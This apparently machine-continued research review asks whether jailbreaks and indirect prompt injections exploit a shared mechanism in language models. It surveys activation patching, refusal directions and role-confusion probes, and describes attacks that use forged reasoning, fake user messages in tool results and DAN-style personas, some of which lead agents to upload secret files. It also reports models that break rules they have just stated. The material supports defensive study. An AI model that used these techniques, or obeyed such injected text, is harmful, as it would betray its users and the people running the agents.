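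Strengthening refusal can work well against jailbreaks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a probe to check each prompt for harm and amplified the refusal direction if the probe found any. In Falcon-Mamba, this cut the success rate from 98.0% to 5.0% for a jailbreak that dictates how the answer must begin, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for jailbreaks that wrap the request in fiction. A harmless injection would probably never trigger the probe, so the refusal direction would not be amplified.

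Amplifying refusal on every input would stop more injections, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job. Attackers can also use refusal against the user, with injections that make an agent refuse legitimate work. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies these injections and finds that a caution-first approach backfires most in models that are otherwise robust.

### The missing experiment

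None of these studies removed or added the refusal direction and then measured whether the model became more or less likely to obey injections. Perhaps no one has published such a test. The studies also didn't compare harmful injections with harmless ones while keeping everything else the same. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited models' responses to prompt injections, but they based their edits on the difference between resisting and complying, not between harmful and harmless requests.

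The experiment should be fairly cheap. Researchers could take an open model and give it a set of harmful and harmless requests, placing each one either in the user's message or in a tool result that the model reads while doing another task. They would then remove the refusal direction and measure how often the model carried out each kind of request. The two hypotheses predict different results:

| Request | If the mechanisms are separate | If the mechanism is shared |
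|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from the user | Model complies more | Model complies more |
| Harmless, in a tool result | Little change | Model complies more |
| Harmful, in a tool result | Model may comply more, because it loses its second barrier | Model complies more |

Only harmless requests in tool results clearly distinguish the hypotheses. Harmless requests from the user would be a control, because the edited model should still carry them out. The unedited model's results would also show whether models resist injections more when the request is harmful.

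Several details could spoil the result:

- If the unedited model already obeys nearly every injection, removing the refusal direction can't raise the rate much further. The model needs to resist a fair share of them to begin with.
- A direction computed from conversations may not capture refusal in an agent. The harmfulness directions that Rodríguez and colleagues found with and without tools had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. Researchers should compute a refusal direction in the tool setting as well.
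- Any edit can damage a model, so researchers should also remove a random direction for comparison and check that the agent still completes the user's task.
- A reasoning model should write new reasoning after the edit, because its old reasoning can keep it refusing.

Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse, by testing whether an edit that helps a model resist injections also helps it resist jailbreaks. *Readable Before Actionable* found a suitable direction to edit by subtracting the average activation in runs where an agent resisted an injection from the average in runs where it obeyed. Weakening that direction in Qwen-2.5-7B cut the success rate of injections in a simulated workplace chat from 34.6% to 21.2%, while a random direction had almost no effect. If the same edit made the model resist jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests, that would be good evidence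 of a shared mechanism.

A negative result would be much less informative. Directions that worked against injections in one setting, such as workplace chat, had little effect in another, such as an agent's stored memory. An edit that often fails to transfer between two kinds of injection could easily fail on jailbreaks too, even if they have something in common with injections.

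## What happens inside a model when it obeys an injected instruction?

Some researchers start from injections instead of harmful requests. They compare runs in which a model obeyed an injected instruction with runs in which it resisted, and look for a place in the network where changing the model's internal state changes whether it obeys.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a model's internal state at one point with a state from another run to see whether its behavior changes. Wen and colleagues used it on three Qwen3 models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which range from 4 to 32 billion parameters. A system prompt told each model to act as a customer-service assistant for AcmeCorp, a fictional widget seller, and to decline anything unrelated to the company. The 300 test queries included blunt commands to ignore those instructions, attacks disguised as stories or role play,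 and ordinary questions. The experiment tested direct prompt injection, since the attacks came from the user and asked the model to leave its role rather than to produce dangerous content.

For each layer, the researchers did the following:

1. They averaged the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, over runs in which it had resisted an attack.
2. They took a run in which the model complied and overwrote its activation at the same layer and token with that average.
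3. They let the model write its answer and recorded whether it now resisted.

The flip rate is the share of compliant runs that a patch reverses. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, patches had little effect up to layer 18, but the flip rate then rose sharply and peaked at about 92% at layer 24. In the other models, it peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the network. The best patch reversed 77% to 92% of compliant runs, depending on the model.

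To check that the patch wasn't just breaking the model, the researchers tried other replacements at the peak layer, including random changes of the same size and average states from compliant runs and ordinary questions. All had much smaller effects. They also used prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, so differences in wording couldn't explain the results. On these prompts, the model resisted 57% of the time without a patch, 93% with the average resistant state, 54% with the average compliant state and 15% with a random change.

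Replacing the whole state at layer 24 flipped the model's decision in 90.5% of cases. Patching only that layer's attention output flipped it in 21%, as did patching only its MLP output. Most of the relevant information had therefore arrived from earlier layers, so layer 24 probably isn't where the model makes the decision.

The information is also fairly compact. An activation in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, but changing it along only eight directions, the ones in which the compliant and resistant states varied most, flipped 81% of cases. A single direction flipped 33%. In a slightly different version of the test, the eight chosen directions flipped 86% of cases and eight random ones flipped 38%, so part of the effect didn't depend on choosing the right directions.

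### What the early layers contain

A simple probe could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model detects an attack long before it determines its response.

Saying that the first layer "recognizes" attacks may be too strong, because a detector at that layer apparently relied on spelling. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, it caught only 13% of the attacks, while a detector at layer 24 caught all of them.

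Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show that such detectors can easily learn features of the conversation other than the injection. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the usual test on agents facing indirect injections, a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.91 to 0.98. Probes trained in the usual way also flagged a median of 80% of conversations that were identical to an attacked one but without the injection. Adding such conversations to the training data cut this to 17%, so activations do carry some information about injections. But a high score at the first layer doesn't show that the model has understood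 anything.

Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning helps show where this information comes from. Wen and colleagues gave the same prompts to the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. In both, a probe at the first layer separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly. The base model complied with 65% of the attacks and the tuned model with 28%. The late-layer difference between complying and resisting was 74% larger in the tuned model. *Readable Before Actionable* also reports that the base model Qwen2.5-7B distinguishes instructions from data almost as well as its tuned version.

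The tuned model obeyed fewer injections than the base model, which complicates the idea that models obey injections because developers trained them to follow instructions. However, tuning also teaches refusal, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. A base model that "complies" may also just be producing a likely continuation of the text.

### From direct to indirect injections

The disguised attacks looked very different from the blunt ones inside Qwen3-4B, and a probe separated them perfectly at every layer. Applying the average state from resisted blunt attacks at layer 30 flipped the outcome of 96.5% of the disguised attacks. The average state from ordinary questions flipped 42.1%, and random noise flipped none. A model can therefore process two kinds of attack differently in its early layers, and both can still respond to the same late change.

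Wen and colleagues then tried this on indirect injections by putting the instruction inside a block of retrieved text. They put the block in the user's message instead of under a tool label, so the model had weaker clues about its source than a real agent would.

Their larger set had 600 prompts on 300 topics, and Qwen3-4B complied with 150 of them. Patching in the average state from resisted prompts in the same set flipped 43.3% at the last layer, but so did random noise of the same size. The researchers suggest that averaging over so many topics hid the difference between complying and resisting.

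The smaller set had 60 prompts framed as support tickets, and the model complied with 44. This time, patching in the average state from resisted *direct* injections at layer 24 reversed 42 of those 44 cases (95.5%). The set's own average state, based on only 16 resisted prompts, reversed 15.9%.

A state that made a small model resist a user's command also made it resist a command in retrieved text, even though no indirect examples were used to derive that state. This is the best evidence so far that direct and indirect injections have something in common inside a model. But the result comes from 44 cases on one model, and there is no reported random-noise control for this transfer. Such a control matters because noise did surprisingly well on the larger set.

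What the patch made the model do is also unclear. The researchers describe the patched answers as coherent refusals. Refusing is right when a customer tells the AcmeCorp assistant to do something unrelated, but when a support ticket contains an injection, the model should ignore the injection and finish the user's task. A model that declined to help at all could still count as resistant. The transferred state may therefore represent something like "turn this request down" instead of "this text has no authority".

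The experiment's results don't extend to jailbreaks, because it didn't test whether a model would produce harmful content. The closest test used a suffix found by GCG, an automated jailbreak method, but the underlying requests were still direct injections. The suffix lowered compliance from 28% to 10%, and patches at layer 24 reversed all 28 remaining cases of compliance.

### Weaker results on natural prompts, reasoning models and agents

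The flip rate was much lower in several other settings. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of a random change of the same size at the same layer.

| Setting | Attack | Cases flipped | Flipped by random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts from two public collections | Direct | 12% | 1% |
| BIPIA's instructions, moved into the user's message | Direct | 70% | 13% |
| Gandalf, a collection written by the public | Direct | 66% | 32% |
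| Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on | Direct | 21% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its network for each token | Direct | 6% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B as an agent, on InjecAgent | Indirect | 28% | 31% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the high rates on BIPIA and Gandalf to repetitive phrasing. They suspect that a reasoning model spreads its decision over the text it writes before answering, so a patch to the end of the prompt comes too early.

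Only the last row of the table tests indirect injection. A probe perfectly separated tool results with an injection from those without one, but patching the state at one token worked no better than noise. The same was true on AgentDojo. Predicting whether the agent would obey was also hard, with an AUROC of 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo.

*Readable Before Actionable* had more success with agents by swapping internal states between matched runs. The researchers paired runs of Qwen2.5-7B in AgentDojo's workplace chat that had the same user task and the same form of tool output. In each pair, the agent obeyed the injection in one run and resisted it in the other. Moving a state from the hijacked run into the resisted one at layer 20 made the agent carry out the attack in 65.4% of the resisted runs, compared with about 6% for a random change. The reverse swap cut the attack's success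 in hijacked runs to 15.2%. Wen and colleagues used a different model and averaged over mixed tasks, and either difference could explain their null result.

Even so, one edit often wasn't enough in runs with several steps. In a separate test, the researchers weakened a direction linked to hijacking, at a single token in layer 24. Attacks then succeeded in 25% of one-step runs but in 84% of runs with three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output instead lowered the rate across all runs from 54.2% to 32.3%. An injected instruction stays in the agent's context, so the model can presumably read it again at the next step.

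### Attention to the injected text

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, measured how much a Qwen3.5-27B agent attended to 90 indirect injections from AgentDojo. Of these, 28 succeeded, 30 partly succeeded and 32 failed. In layers 31 to 47, the model attended much more to the injected text when the attack succeeded.

To test whether this attention was a cause, they blocked it:

- Blocking attention to the injected text in layers 31 to 47 changed the agent's tool calls in 9 of the 28 successful cases (32%).
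- Blocking it in layers 3 to 27 changed 4 cases (14%).
- Blocking it in layers 51 to 63 changed 3 cases (11%).

Chen and colleagues also turned the attention up or down without blocking it. The strongest reduction changed the outcome in 10 of the 28 successful cases, and the strongest increase changed it in 15 of the 32 failures. Small adjustments did little. They take this as a sign that an injection must receive enough attention to cross a threshold.

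Attention clearly has some influence, but it probably isn't the whole mechanism. In 19 of the 28 cases where the injection succeeded, the agent made the same tool calls even when it could not attend to the injection in the layers that supposedly mattered most. Blocking attention in those layers also changed the tool calls in only five more cases than blocking it in earlier layers.

Activation patching changed only 4% to 7% of cases in this study. The researchers conclude that attention, not a change in the model's internal representation, separates successful injections from failed ones. That conflicts with *Readable Before Actionable*, although Chen and colleagues made a different comparison, swapping states between an earlier and a later wording of the same injection. They also didn't examine jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether a successful jailbreak draws more attention in the same layers.

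### A detector that also caught jailbreaks

In at least one experiment, a detector for injections also caught jailbreaks. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector for "task drift", which means that outside text has pulled a model away from its user's request. They recorded the activation at the last token twice, once after the model had read only the user's task and once after it had also read a document. If a is that activation, u the user's task and d the document, the detector looks at the difference:

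Δ = a(u + d) − a(u)

A simple classifier then learned to separate the differences produced by clean documents from those produced by documents with an injected task. All the injected tasks in training were harmless, such as trivia questions and translations. The test set added malicious questions, coding tasks and two kinds of jailbreak. At the best layer, the classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of six models, and 0.934 for one of them on a harder private test set. Jailbreaks scored lower than other injected tasks on some models, but still higher than clean documents.

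The detector caught jailbreaks it had not been trained on, but all of them were hidden in retrieved documents. Abdelnabi and colleagues assumed that the user's own request could be trusted and did not test jailbreaks typed by a user. The method isn't suited to those, because a typed jailbreak is part of u and so appears on both sides of the subtraction. In an ordinary chat, there may also be no document. The detector flagged both jailbreaks and trivia questions because they were instructions in the wrong place. Its results therefore give little evidence about whether jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections exploit the same weakness.

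The scores were also about the same whether the model carried out the injected task, refused it or never mentioned it. The detector therefore measures whether the model was exposed to an injection, not whether it obeyed. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations across 18 collections of harmless text and attacks, including jailbreaks typed by users, and tested them on collections left out of training. The probes detected 70.8% of jailbreaks when only the tested collection was left out, and 69.8% when the whole jailbreak category was left out. For indirect injections, the figures were 62.3% and 61.6%. By contrast, detection of plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when their whole category was left out.

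This is only weak evidence that jailbreaks and injections share a signal. The probe hardly seemed to need examples of one category to detect it, but some mixed collections that stayed in training also contained jailbreaks. Fomin could also use the same activations to tell which collection a prompt came from 89% of the time, so the probes may partly have learned what attack datasets look like. Even if both attacks do share a signal, the model may not use it when deciding whether to comply.

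### Does a shared late stage mean a shared failure?

The location of the effective patches is weak evidence of a shared failure, because harmless decisions show the same pattern. *Readable Before Actionable* describes an experiment in which the model had to name the right tool for one user's question about the weather and another's request for a sum, with no attack to resist or rule to break. Swapping the state at the last token had little effect through layer 14, but by layer 18 it changed the chosen tool every time.

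The patching method may explain much of this. Replacing the last token's state early in the network leaves the rest of the prompt untouched, so later layers can still read the original request from there. Replacing it late overwrites an answer that is nearly ready. Almost any decision about what to write next, including a decision to write a phishing email, should therefore appear to happen in the late layers under this method.

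The transfer from direct to indirect injections is better evidence than the shared location, because it depended on which state the researchers patched in. But two different errors could still lead to the same final state. A model might obey a user because it ranks the user above the developer, and obey a support ticket because it mistakes the ticket for the user. If the alternative to obeying is a polite refusal in both cases, the same patch could produce that refusal without correcting either error.

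The tool experiment also shows that a direction's name can be misleading, since a direction that looks like a measure of authority can evidently affect choices in which authority isn't at issue. The researchers had computed a direction that separates instructions from data. Swapping only the part of the state along that direction changed 82% to 98% of tool choices at layers 18 to 22, even though both requests were genuine instructions from a user.

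A better test would patch internal states from refused harmful requests into runs where an agent is obeying a harmless injection. If the agent then ignored the injection and finished its user's task, that would suggest that jailbreaks and injections affect the same judgment about what to obey. If it refused to do anything, the two attacks might share only the last step before a refusal.

*Readable Before Actionable* also edited the model's internal state at the injected words instead of at the last token of the prompt. This cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 84.4% to 28.1%, slightly more than editing the last token did. An edit at the injected words is also less likely to work simply by determining how the answer begins. Nobody in these studies tried the same edit on the words of a jailbreak.

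## Does confusion about who is speaking underlie both?

A model might obey a web page because it mistakes the page's words for its user's. It might also answer a harmful request because it mistakes part of the user's message for its own reasoning. If both happen, some jailbreaks and injections share a cause that operates before the model decides whether to comply. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that both do. They use "role confusion" to mean that a model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, whatever its label.

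### Measuring which role a model perceives

Role confusion is hard to measure because role labels and writing style normally go together. Text labeled as a user message tends to be a question or request, while text labeled as a model's reasoning tends to consist of clipped notes. A classifier trained on ordinary conversations could learn to identify roles by style rather than by label.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by training "role probes" on identical text under different labels:

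1. They took 250 passages from collections of web text and similar material, none of it written as a conversation.
2. They made five copies of each passage and labeled them as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text.
3. They ran the copies through a model, recorded the activation at each token, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label.

The five copies contain the same words, so the probe can only learn what the label does to the activations. For a token with activation h, it gives a probability for each role, such as:

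Userness = P(user | h)

The equivalent for reasoning is CoTness, from "chain of thought".

The researchers then applied the probes to real text. In a short chat about growing tomatoes, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, averaged 85% CoTness. The average hardly changed when they removed every label (83%) or labeled the whole conversation as one user message (85%). The probe was trained only on labels, yet its output depended on style, which suggests that the model represents labels and style in overlapping ways.

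The test closest to an indirect prompt injection used 200 real conversations and four open models. When Ye and colleagues relabeled the users' messages as tool output, the messages' average Userness was still 76% to 88%, depending on the model. That was only 3 to 12 percentage points lower than with the correct label.

These figures are a probe's outputs, so they measure the model's internal representations only indirectly. A linear probe reads only certain directions in the activations, and the model could encode accurate information about the label elsewhere. The four models also have only 20 to 120 billion parameters.

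### Forged reasoning in chats and agents

To exploit role confusion, Ye and colleagues added a forged passage to a request that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Another model wrote the passage, and the attacker got one try, with no revisions.

The chat experiment, which tested jailbreaks, used the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on three GPT-5 models and over 80% on o4-mini and two gpt-oss models. The figures for standard jailbreaks came from OpenAI's own reports, so the comparison with them is loose. Forged reasoning also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on models from three other developers.

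The agent experiment tested indirect prompt injection by having an agent summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets from its workspace. The command alone worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

One technique therefore works as both a jailbreak and an indirect prompt injection. Two further tests on the chat requests suggest that the forged passages did not succeed simply by being persuasive. In one, the passages gave absurd reasons for complying, such as the user's clothes or the time of day. They worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. In the other, a model reworded the passages in ordinary prose while keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

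Small changes in wording had large effects. Smoothing out the clipped sentences cut the rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing just the phrase "The user" cut it to 42%. Ye and colleagues report these figures for gpt-oss-20b, but the 61% matches their average for all the models, and elsewhere they give a rate of over 80% for that model.

### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

If role confusion drives these attacks, they should succeed more often when the model misperceives their text more strongly. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 original and reworded chat attacks by the CoTness of the forged passage. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

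For agents, they left out the forged reasoning and put one fixed command inside 212 different wrappers, which attributed it to the user, a tool or the assistant. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2% in the lowest-Userness group to 70% in the highest. Userness still predicted success after they accounted for the role named in the wrapper. In their regression, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

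Perceived role may predict whether an attack succeeds without causing it to succeed. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, reproduced the direction of the main results on gpt-oss-20b and then tried to change the perceived role without changing the text. Using 16 harmful questions, Mogford pushed the model's activations along the probe's reasoning direction. This changed CoTness but not the attacks' success rate. The method was probably too weak for this to count against role confusion, since pushing along a direction built specifically to change compliance also had little effect. Replacing all the activations at the forged passage with those from the reworded version cut success from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size.

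Two of Mogford's findings count somewhat against the causal claim. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded passages lay outside the probe's role directions. CoTness also did not predict success among passages written in the same style. The rise from 9% to 90% might therefore reflect some other difference between the two styles.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe measures role perception but doesn't supply the direction that controls it. The causal claim rests instead on instrumental variables, a method from economics in which researchers vary something that should affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. Here they vary the wrapper, which changes the perceived role while the command stays the same. The author conceded that the chat experiment is harder to interpret, because rewording changes many things at once.

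This argument works only if the wrapper doesn't affect the model in any other way. A wrapper that imitates a chat message might also make the command stand out from the page or look more like an instruction. The author argued that any realistic alternative explanation would amount to role identity or a part of it, but whether looking like an instruction is part of a role depends partly on how "role" is defined.

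A later experiment on gpt-oss-20b gave more direct evidence about agents. The researchers took the model's activations on a command labeled as the user's and subtracted its activations on the same command labeled as tool text. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the attack's success rate from nearly zero to nearly 80%, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The evidence that role confusion causes attacks to succeed is therefore stronger for indirect injections than for jailbreaks.

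### Perceiving a role or memorizing attacks

Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist an injection. It could have genuine role perception and ignore any command on a web page, however the attacker phrased it, or it could memorize attacks, in which case it would recognize familiar ones, such as requests for files of secrets, but miss new ones. They think current models mostly memorize, and that defense will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" until this changes. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) highlighted this conclusion in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*.

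These aren't the only possibilities. Uploading a file of secrets, for example, could easily trigger an ordinary refusal.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) separated refusal from role perception by giving models the same tasks either from the real user or in a fake user message inside a tool result. The fake message included imitations of the markers that software puts around real user messages. The software converts imitation markers into ordinary text, so a model could in principle always tell them from real ones. The table shows how often models carried out the attackers' tasks in AgentDojo's office setting.

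| Model | Real user asked | Fake user message in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Claude Opus 5 obeyed the fake user about as often as the real one. In another test, Edelman and colleagues drew the attacker's tasks from the same pool of everyday chores as the user's. The attack worked over 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The attacker had an easier job in both tests because no software filtered the tool results or altered suspicious characters.

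The near-equal rates for Opus 5 suggest that a fake user message carries the user's authority but doesn't get around the refusals that apply to the user. In a jailbreak, the attacker is already the user and gains nothing by impersonating one, so a jailbreak that relies on role confusion has to imitate a source the model treats as more authoritative, such as the system prompt or the model's own reasoning.

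Edelman and colleagues also complicate the idea that models identify roles by style. They asked models whether a conversation snippet came from a tool result. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong when a tool result contained user-like text, but it failed when fake markers surrounded random text. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the user-like text. Training Qwen3.5-27B to recognize one of these deceptions gave it little or no protection against the other.

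They explain this as a failure to generalize. In ordinary training data, the real markers, layout and writing style all identify the speaker correctly, so a model can rely on any of them without making mistakes.

The CoinRun agent's training was ambiguous in much the same way, but that agent ended up pursuing the wrong goal. A model that mistakes a web page for its user may still have the right goal, obeying its user, and be wrong about who is speaking. This could count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' loose definition, but on a stricter view it is a failure of perception and the model's goal is not at fault.

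### Knowing the source and obeying anyway

Other researchers think models often detect an injection and act on it anyway. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* calls this a "knowledge–action gap". In eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, probes could detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. In 47.0% of 634 examined Qwen3-8B turns where the probe had detected an injection, the model recognized the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it never mentioned the risk.

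This doesn't directly contradict the role confusion explanation, because a model could notice something suspicious without knowing whose words it was reading. But the researchers also asked Qwen3-8B to choose between pairs of statements about its situation. The statement that best matched the probe was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." A model that believes this has correctly identified where the command is. The test doesn't show, however, that Qwen3-8B believed it in the runs where the attack succeeded.

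In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared several internal signals on 2,000 indirect injections per model. They adapted the role probes to measure how much the injected text resembled a system message. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts with this probe and with PIShield, a detector trained to spot injections.

| Signal | Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
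|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Role probe | Gemma 4 26B | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield | Gemma 4 26B | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Injections that look most like attacks may be the easiest for a model to reject, while those that resemble a trusted role influence it more. This supports the role confusion explanation, but a measure of the model's attention distinguished successful attacks even better than the role probe did, with scores of 0.95 and 0.89. The researchers also added successful attacks that presented the injected command as authoritative, which may have favored the role probe.

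*Readable Before Actionable* gives reason for caution about any such signal, though. The direction that controlled a model's choice of tool in the paper's simple tests had almost no effect on the success of AgentDojo attacks.

Experiments on direct prompt injection offer clearer examples of a model breaking a rule it had correctly identified. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) read the reasoning of three models in cases where they had followed a user's message over a conflicting system prompt, to check whether the model had overlooked an instruction, misjudged which one took priority, or reasoned correctly and then disobeyed. On conflicts about security, Qwen3.6-35B mostly misjudged the priority, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reasoned correctly and disobeyed. In one example, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing an access code, but the model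 then revealed the code while rewriting its instructions as pseudocode.

In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Compliance was 61.7% when one unrelated exchange came in between and zero when there were eight. Yet when asked to check for a conflict, the model found one almost every time, so it had the information it needed but didn't use it when answering.

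*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found a similar pattern when the system prompt and the user set different tasks. In eight of nine models, the most common failure was to state the right choice and then give the wrong answer. A response had to match the expected answer completely, so some of these failures may reflect a lack of ability rather than disobedience. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what happens inside it.

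Two studies of model activations during conflicts between system prompts and users give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that models detected these conflicts more strongly than conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to authority, but resolved only the social ones consistently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used probes to predict the winning side with 93% to 97% accuracy. However, equally accurate probes pointed in different directions, so accurate prediction doesn't identify the signal that the model uses.

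The best evidence for a failure of perception comes from fake user messages in tool results. Edelman and colleagues asked two models who had sent each part of a tool result. The models named the wrong source for every injection that had fooled them and for nothing else. Their answers aren't reliable if an attacker expects the question, because the attacker could add an instruction to lie about the source.

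Both kinds of failure probably occur. Misperception explains attacks that imitate a trusted speaker, while disobedience better explains why a model breaks a rule it has just stated correctly.

### Jailbreaks that impersonate no one

Ye and colleagues say in a footnote that jailbreaking is broader than the attacks they study. They cover only jailbreaks that impersonate a more privileged role, which leaves out many common ones.

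A user who asks for a phishing message as part of a film scene isn't pretending to be anyone else. The model can identify the speaker correctly and still write the message. In a jailbreak that escalates gradually, every message comes from the user. Base64 text doesn't sound like a system prompt or a model's reasoning, and the request to Claude Fable 5 to fix some code was an ordinary user's request, whether or not it was a jailbreak. Edelman and colleagues also distinguish invented scenarios, which try to bypass the instruction hierarchy, from fake user messages, which exploit it.

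Perfect role perception would therefore help against some attacks of each kind:

| Attack | Type | Would perfect role perception help? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning in a user's message | Jailbreak | Yes |
| Fictional frame, gradual escalation or encoded request | Jailbreak | Probably not |
| Web page text that imitates the user | Indirect injection | Yes, if the model also obeys the hierarchy |
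| Web page text that poses as a routine step in the task | Indirect injection | Only partly, because the model may know the source and still think the task requires the step |

The account might also apply to gradual escalation. Ye and colleagues noticed that CoTness rose as a forged passage went on, and they suggest that a similar build-up might explain why some very long jailbreaks work, though they did not test this.

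Some attacks exploit a model's trust in its own words without any role confusion. Willison describes one from the August 2026 research on encrypted reasoning. The attacker gets a model to think about uploading private data, then feeds the encrypted reasoning to another model, which becomes much more likely to upload the data. The text is in the reasoning role, so the second model identifies its role correctly. The same is true when an attacker supplies the first words of a model's answer. Anthropic removed the feature that allows this from its Claude 4.6 models, so attackers can't use it to write in the model's role, but they can still imitate that role.

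Ye and colleagues leave open whether their account covers other kinds of attack. Researchers could check by running role probes on successful jailbreaks that use fiction or gradual escalation. If the probes still classify the text as the user's, role confusion can't explain those jailbreaks.

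## Does training against one attack protect against the other?

To find out whether jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections share a remedy, researchers can train a model against only one of them and test it on both. OpenAI researchers have tried this twice, each time training on conflicts between instructions and leaving out jailbreaks.

### Training on injections and testing on jailbreaks

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on direct prompt injections, indirect prompt injections and attempts to extract the system prompt. For most of these attacks, the correct answer was the one the model would have given without the attacker's instruction. To make the indirect examples, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first. They also included acceptable instructions, such as a user asking a car dealer's chatbot to speak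 Spanish, so that GPT-3.5 Turbo wouldn't learn to ignore users altogether.

The trained model's resistance to jailbreaks was over 30% higher than that of a copy given the same fine-tuning without the hierarchy examples. It was also better at resisting injections in the output of non-browser tools, which the training had not covered.

The jailbreak result is weaker evidence for a shared remedy than it looks, because Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest authority in their hierarchy. A model that had learned only to rank its sources should have given a jailbreak more weight there, not less, so the model they tested must have learned something else as well.

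The trained model may have learned what attacks look like. Its training included some jailbreak language, since in one example a user tells the model that it is now DAN, the jailbreak persona, and the correct answer is a refusal. The trained model also refused more harmless requests when they were wrapped in jailbreak text. In the jailbreak tests, GPT-4 judged only whether the model refused, so a model that rejected anything resembling a jailbreak would have scored well.

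### Rules that a program can check

Guo and colleagues ran a more careful version of the experiment on GPT-5-Mini. Each of their training tasks has a rule from a higher-ranked role, a blank space for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys the rule. The rules are simple, such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi". For each task, training works as follows:

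1. An attacker model without safety guardrails reads the rule and writes a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break it.
2. The attacker tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and the program reports whether the rule held.
3. The attacker revises the message and tries again until it is satisfied or has used up its attempts.
4. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times. The program scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that obeyed the rule more likely.

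The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it practices against a defender that keeps improving. In some tasks the message only looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure.

The training worked well against direct prompt injection, the attack it most resembles. Paid human testers who could keep revising their attacks got the original model to break its rules in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model.

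Resistance to indirect injections also improved, from 0.44 to 1.00 on OpenAI's internal test but only from 0.88 to 0.91 on CyberSecEval 2, a public test that mixes direct and indirect injections. Both tests use fixed sets of attacks. The internal test also includes attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, which a model might refuse because the emails are harmful rather than because the instructions come from a tool.

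The internal result could still be an important case of transfer. In every training example Guo and colleagues print, the attack is in a user's message, not a tool result. If the whole dataset is like this, training on direct injection alone was enough to stop every indirect injection in that test. However, they don't say whether any training attacks came through tools.

The evidence on harmful requests from users depends on having a safety policy in the system prompt. Guo and colleagues wrote a policy for each kind of forbidden content and tested the model on difficult conversations typical of real use. Unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. They think this happened because the policy turns a jailbreak into a direct prompt injection, where the harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, which is the kind of conflict the model was trained on.

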